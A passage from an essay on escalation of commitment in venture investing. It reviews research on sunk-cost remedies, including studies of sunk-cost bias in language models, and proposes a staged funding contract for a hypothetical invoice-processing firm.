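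The two experiments used different tasks, so their results do not show who should write the rule. But people who write their own rule can make it lenient or reinterpret it later. The invoice firm's investors should therefore put the limit in the funding contract instead of relying on the founder's promise to stop or on their own.

A spending limit can cause the opposite error, which is quitting a project that is worth finishing. Heath (1995) argued in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* that people set mental budgets for a project and quit when the budget runs out, even if continuing would be profitable. In his account, people escalate mainly when they have set no budget or cannot easily track what they spend. Suppose the invoice firm uses up its $20 million and needs another $3 million that is certain to finish the job. Finishing is worth $43 million and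 selling is worth $5 million, so investors who stop because the budget is gone lose $38 million. The limit is therefore better used to trigger a review than to end the project automatically.

### A new decision-maker

Some evidence from real companies supports changing the person who decides. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) found that banks with more turnover among senior managers set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off.

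New managers may have judged the loans more accurately, but they also had a reason to write them off early, because their predecessors would get the blame and later results would look better. Some managers may also have left because the loans were already going bad. The study therefore supports the claim that newcomers recognise losses sooner, but it does not show whether the borrowers they gave up on were worth supporting.

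*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested two pieces of advice that Barry Staw and Jerry Ross had given managers. One was to let someone else make the later decisions. The other was to reassure the original decision-maker that the first choice had been reasonable, so that failure would feel less threatening.

The participants were 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. They imagined that either they or a predecessor had authorised $100,000 to win a sale. The company had spent $60,000 of it, and the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Half read that the spending had shown good judgement, and half that it had shown poor judgement. Everyone could either stop or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting the $100,000 back. Continuing would lose $20,000 on average.

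The researchers also asked for the lowest chance of winning the sale at which each person would continue.

| Who authorised the spending | Feedback | Would continue | Lowest acceptable chance (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

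Reassurance backfired among people who had made the first decision, more than doubling the share who continued. Changing the decision-maker made little difference overall, with 50% of the original decision-makers saying they would continue, compared with 45% of the successors.

The last column shows a better reason to bring in a successor. Spending $40,000 for a chance to recover $100,000 breaks even when the chance is 40%, and the successors' average answers were almost exactly 40%. Reassured decision-makers were too willing to continue, and criticised ones were too quick to stop. Dunegan and colleagues recommend keeping the original managers and presenting disappointing results to them in a negative light, but on these figures that would replace one error with the other. Managers who expect blame also have a reason to hide bad results, though nobody could do so in this experiment because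 everyone received accurate information.

Individual answers varied widely, and the averages leave out 18 people who gave no figure because the chance would not have changed their answer. Many successors also accepted the losing gamble when they had to choose. The two feedback groups also read different wording of the options ("save the remaining $40,000" versus "accept a loss of $60,000"), so praise and blame may not explain the whole difference.

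The theory behind changing the decision-maker has also become less certain. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) repeated Staw's 1976 experiment on personal responsibility in a preregistered study and found only partial support for the theory.

Someone new to the project may still be influenced by earlier ones. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project and having abandoned a promising one had distinct effects on managers' later escalation. An investor choosing an outside judge should therefore ask whether that person has made either mistake.

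### Accountability for the method

Simonson and Staw also found that people escalated less when they had to answer for how they made the decision, and tended to escalate more when they had to answer for its result. This suggests a simple safeguard, which is to have the investment committee judge partners on their reasoning instead of their returns.

The accountability finding has not been replicated. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second attempt, with more participants and stronger accountability, also found no effect. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study. These experiments concerned accountability, so they neither support nor undermine the result on minimum targets.

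Written forecasts are still useful to whoever judges the project later, but a committee should not expect that holding partners accountable for how they decide will make them more willing to stop.

### Asking a language model

A language model may seem an ideal outsider because it did not choose the original investment and has no career to protect. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's investment task for one OpenAI model, o4-mini-2025-04-16, and ran the task 6,500 times with the model in different roles.

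| Role given to the model | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investor dividing $20 million between two divisions | 2,000 | After bad results, the division funded first received $4.7 million if the model had chosen it and $5.2 million if a predecessor had |
| Adviser to an executive | 2,000 | After bad results, the model supported none of 500 plans to reinvest |
| Two copies deciding as equals | 251 | 99.2% escalated |
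| Two copies, one deciding and one advising | 249 | 46.2% escalated |
| Executive with a personal stake in a failing division | 2,000 | The failing division received 69% of $50 million on average |

When investing alone, the model moved money away from the struggling division, slightly more so when it had chosen that division itself. In Staw's original experiment, people responsible for a bad result put more money into the division that had produced it.

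The results from the other roles are harder to interpret. For the adviser, the paper's overall total counts support for moving the money elsewhere as support for escalation, so only the figure for plans to reinvest is clear. For the two copies, the paper reports an average allocation of 48.7% to one division across all trials, but its averages for the two groups, 46.2% and 99.2%, would combine to about 73%. The near-universal escalation among equals needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

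In the last role, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, owned stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. The study had no comparison group without these pressures. An executive with those options could also gain personally from funding the division, so the model may have been playing the part accurately. Investors should still leave their personal stakes out of the prompt, because a partner who tells a model how much their reputation depends on the invoice firm may get an answer that suits the partner instead of the fund.

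Telling a model to be objective may not help either. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on several families of bias. Sunk costs belong to the judgement biases, but the study reports no separate result for them. It counted a judgement as accurate if the model's answer did not change when the researchers added information designed to bias it.

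An instruction to think carefully and consider only objective facts and expected outcomes reduced average accuracy on judgement biases by 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing, where the wording of a choice changes the answer, but fell from 33.4% to 16.8% on mental accounting, where people treat money differently depending on its category. Heath's budgets are a form of mental accounting, so this decline is relevant to funding decisions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may interfere with useful rules of thumb.

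The judgement tests come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 models available at the time and found each of 30 biases in at least some of them.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on Jev 1.13.0, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. Jev answered a sunk-cost problem from Arkes and Blumer and an edited version of it, 2,000 times in total, and rejected the investment every time. But mentioning past spending raised the average probability it assigned to investing from 1% to about 6% or 7% in the original problem, depending on the order of the options, and from zero to about 9% in the edited version.

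The increase matters if software acts on the probability instead of the answer. Suppose a fund uses Jev to screen requests and sends a partner every request for which Jev's probability of investing is above 5%. In the original problem, mentioning past spending would be enough to send the same bad project to a partner.

Rejecting every request is the right answer in this test, so the test cannot show whether Jev would recognise a project worth finishing. Jev may also have done well because the problem was familiar. On a well-known probability problem, Jev was right in all 500 trials, but on an edited version it was wrong in all 500. Imperatrice and colleagues also report that earlier studies of sunk costs in language models disagree, with one finding little sensitivity and another finding effects that varied in strength and direction.

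None of these experiments gave investors a model's advice and checked whether they then made better decisions. The results also apply only to the versions tested, most of which are well behind the models available in late 2026. An investor can check any current model by submitting the same request in two separate conversations, mentioning the $80 million already spent in only one of them. If the future costs and benefits are the same but the recommendation changes, past spending has influenced it. Adding a request that clearly deserves funding would catch a model that passes the first check only because it rejects everything.

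### A staged offer for the invoice firm

The remedies with the best support are a limit that the people running the project did not set, and a judge who did not make the first decision. The investors could build both into an offer like this:

1. They pay $5 million for a first stage of six months.
2. An outside assessor then measures the manual share on invoices from new customers, ideally 40 of them.
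3. If the manual share is above 20%, funding ends.
4. Someone who had no part in the earlier investments decides whether the firm has met the condition.
5. If it has, a new investor sets the price of the next stage and pays $5 million of the remaining $15 million. The existing investors pay the rest at the same price.

No experiment has tested these terms together, and each has a weakness.

The founder can still game the measure of the manual share by choosing easy customers or hiding corrections. New customers are harder to prepare for than existing ones, but only if the assessor chooses them, or at least chooses which of their invoices to test. The assessor also needs to check for hidden labour and errors. Even then, engineers may work only on what the test measures and neglect the cost of running the software. If the firm doesn't win 40 customers in six months, potential customers could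 supply old invoices for a trial. Whoever pays the assessor has some influence, so the founder and the investors should choose one together and split the fee.

**Setting the limit.** A limit of 20% is right only if it matches the point at which the investors would want to stop. After the first stage, spending another $15 million is better than selling for $5 million if the chance of success is above about 37%. Before the test, the investors should therefore decide what manual share would lower their estimate of that chance to 37%, and use that share as the limit. They have to rely on judgement, because no records link a firm's manual share on new customers to its chance of finishing.

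Choosing the limit this way also makes renegotiation less likely. Suppose the investors set a much stricter limit of 10% to frighten the founder, and the firm reaches 12%. If they still think the chance of success is 60%, paying is worth $14.6 million and selling is worth $5 million, so they will want to waive the limit. A founder who foresees this will not take the limit seriously.

Some renegotiation is reasonable even with a well-chosen limit, since the firm might miss it because its AI supplier had an outage during the test. The contract could list a few such reasons and let only the outside judge accept them, but it cannot list every legitimate reason, and a determined founder will find one that almost fits. Investors can make the limit more credible by not setting aside the other $15 million, but then a firm that passes may still run out of money.

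**Stopping a good project by accident.** A test on thousands of invoices can still be imprecise if they come from only a few customers. Suppose the firm's true average on new customers is 17%, which is good enough, but individual customers typically differ from that average by 15 percentage points in either direction. The measured average would exceed 20% about a quarter of the time with ten customers and about a tenth of the time with 40.

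When a sound project fails the test, the investors lose $26 million, the difference between finishing and selling it. If a quarter of sound projects failed, the chance of success needed to justify the first stage would rise from about 19% to 26%. To reduce these failures, the contract could require a second test, on different customers, whenever the first result is between 17% and 23%. The second test would take three more months and add about $0.5 million in operating losses, which is small compared with $26 million. It would also give a bad project another chance to pass by luck, so the contract should allow only one retest and combine its result with the first.

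**Using an outside judge.** A judge who did not choose the investment knows less about it and may stop too readily, as people without responsibility for the first bet did in the card game. The judge's incentives may also favour stopping, because the judge shares the blame if the firm continues and fails, while the earlier partners take the blame for the loss if the judge closes it. Once the firm is closed, nobody will know whether it would have succeeded.

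The judge should see the original forecasts, test results and estimated cost to complete, and write down a chance of success before discussing the case with the partners. The file can leave out the $80 million, but this would not remove the completion effect, because the judge would still know that the founder calls the work nearly finished.

**Inviting a new investor.** A new investor risks money and so has more reason than an adviser to examine the firm closely. But the investor also wants a low price, so a low offer may reflect bargaining more than doubt about the software. If the contract makes the new investor's money essential, a bad market can close a firm that passed every test. Instead, if the new investor refuses, the outside judge could consider why and decide whether the existing investors should pay the whole $15 million.

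The existing investors' choice to invest or not can also mislead the newcomer. If they decline, the newcomer will suspect that they know something bad. If they promise to invest, the newcomer may rely on that promise instead of testing the software, and the price will then contain little new information. A venture firm that often invests alongside them may also agree to a generous price and expect the same favour later. The $5 million share is meant to make such a favour expensive, but that is a small sum for a large fund.
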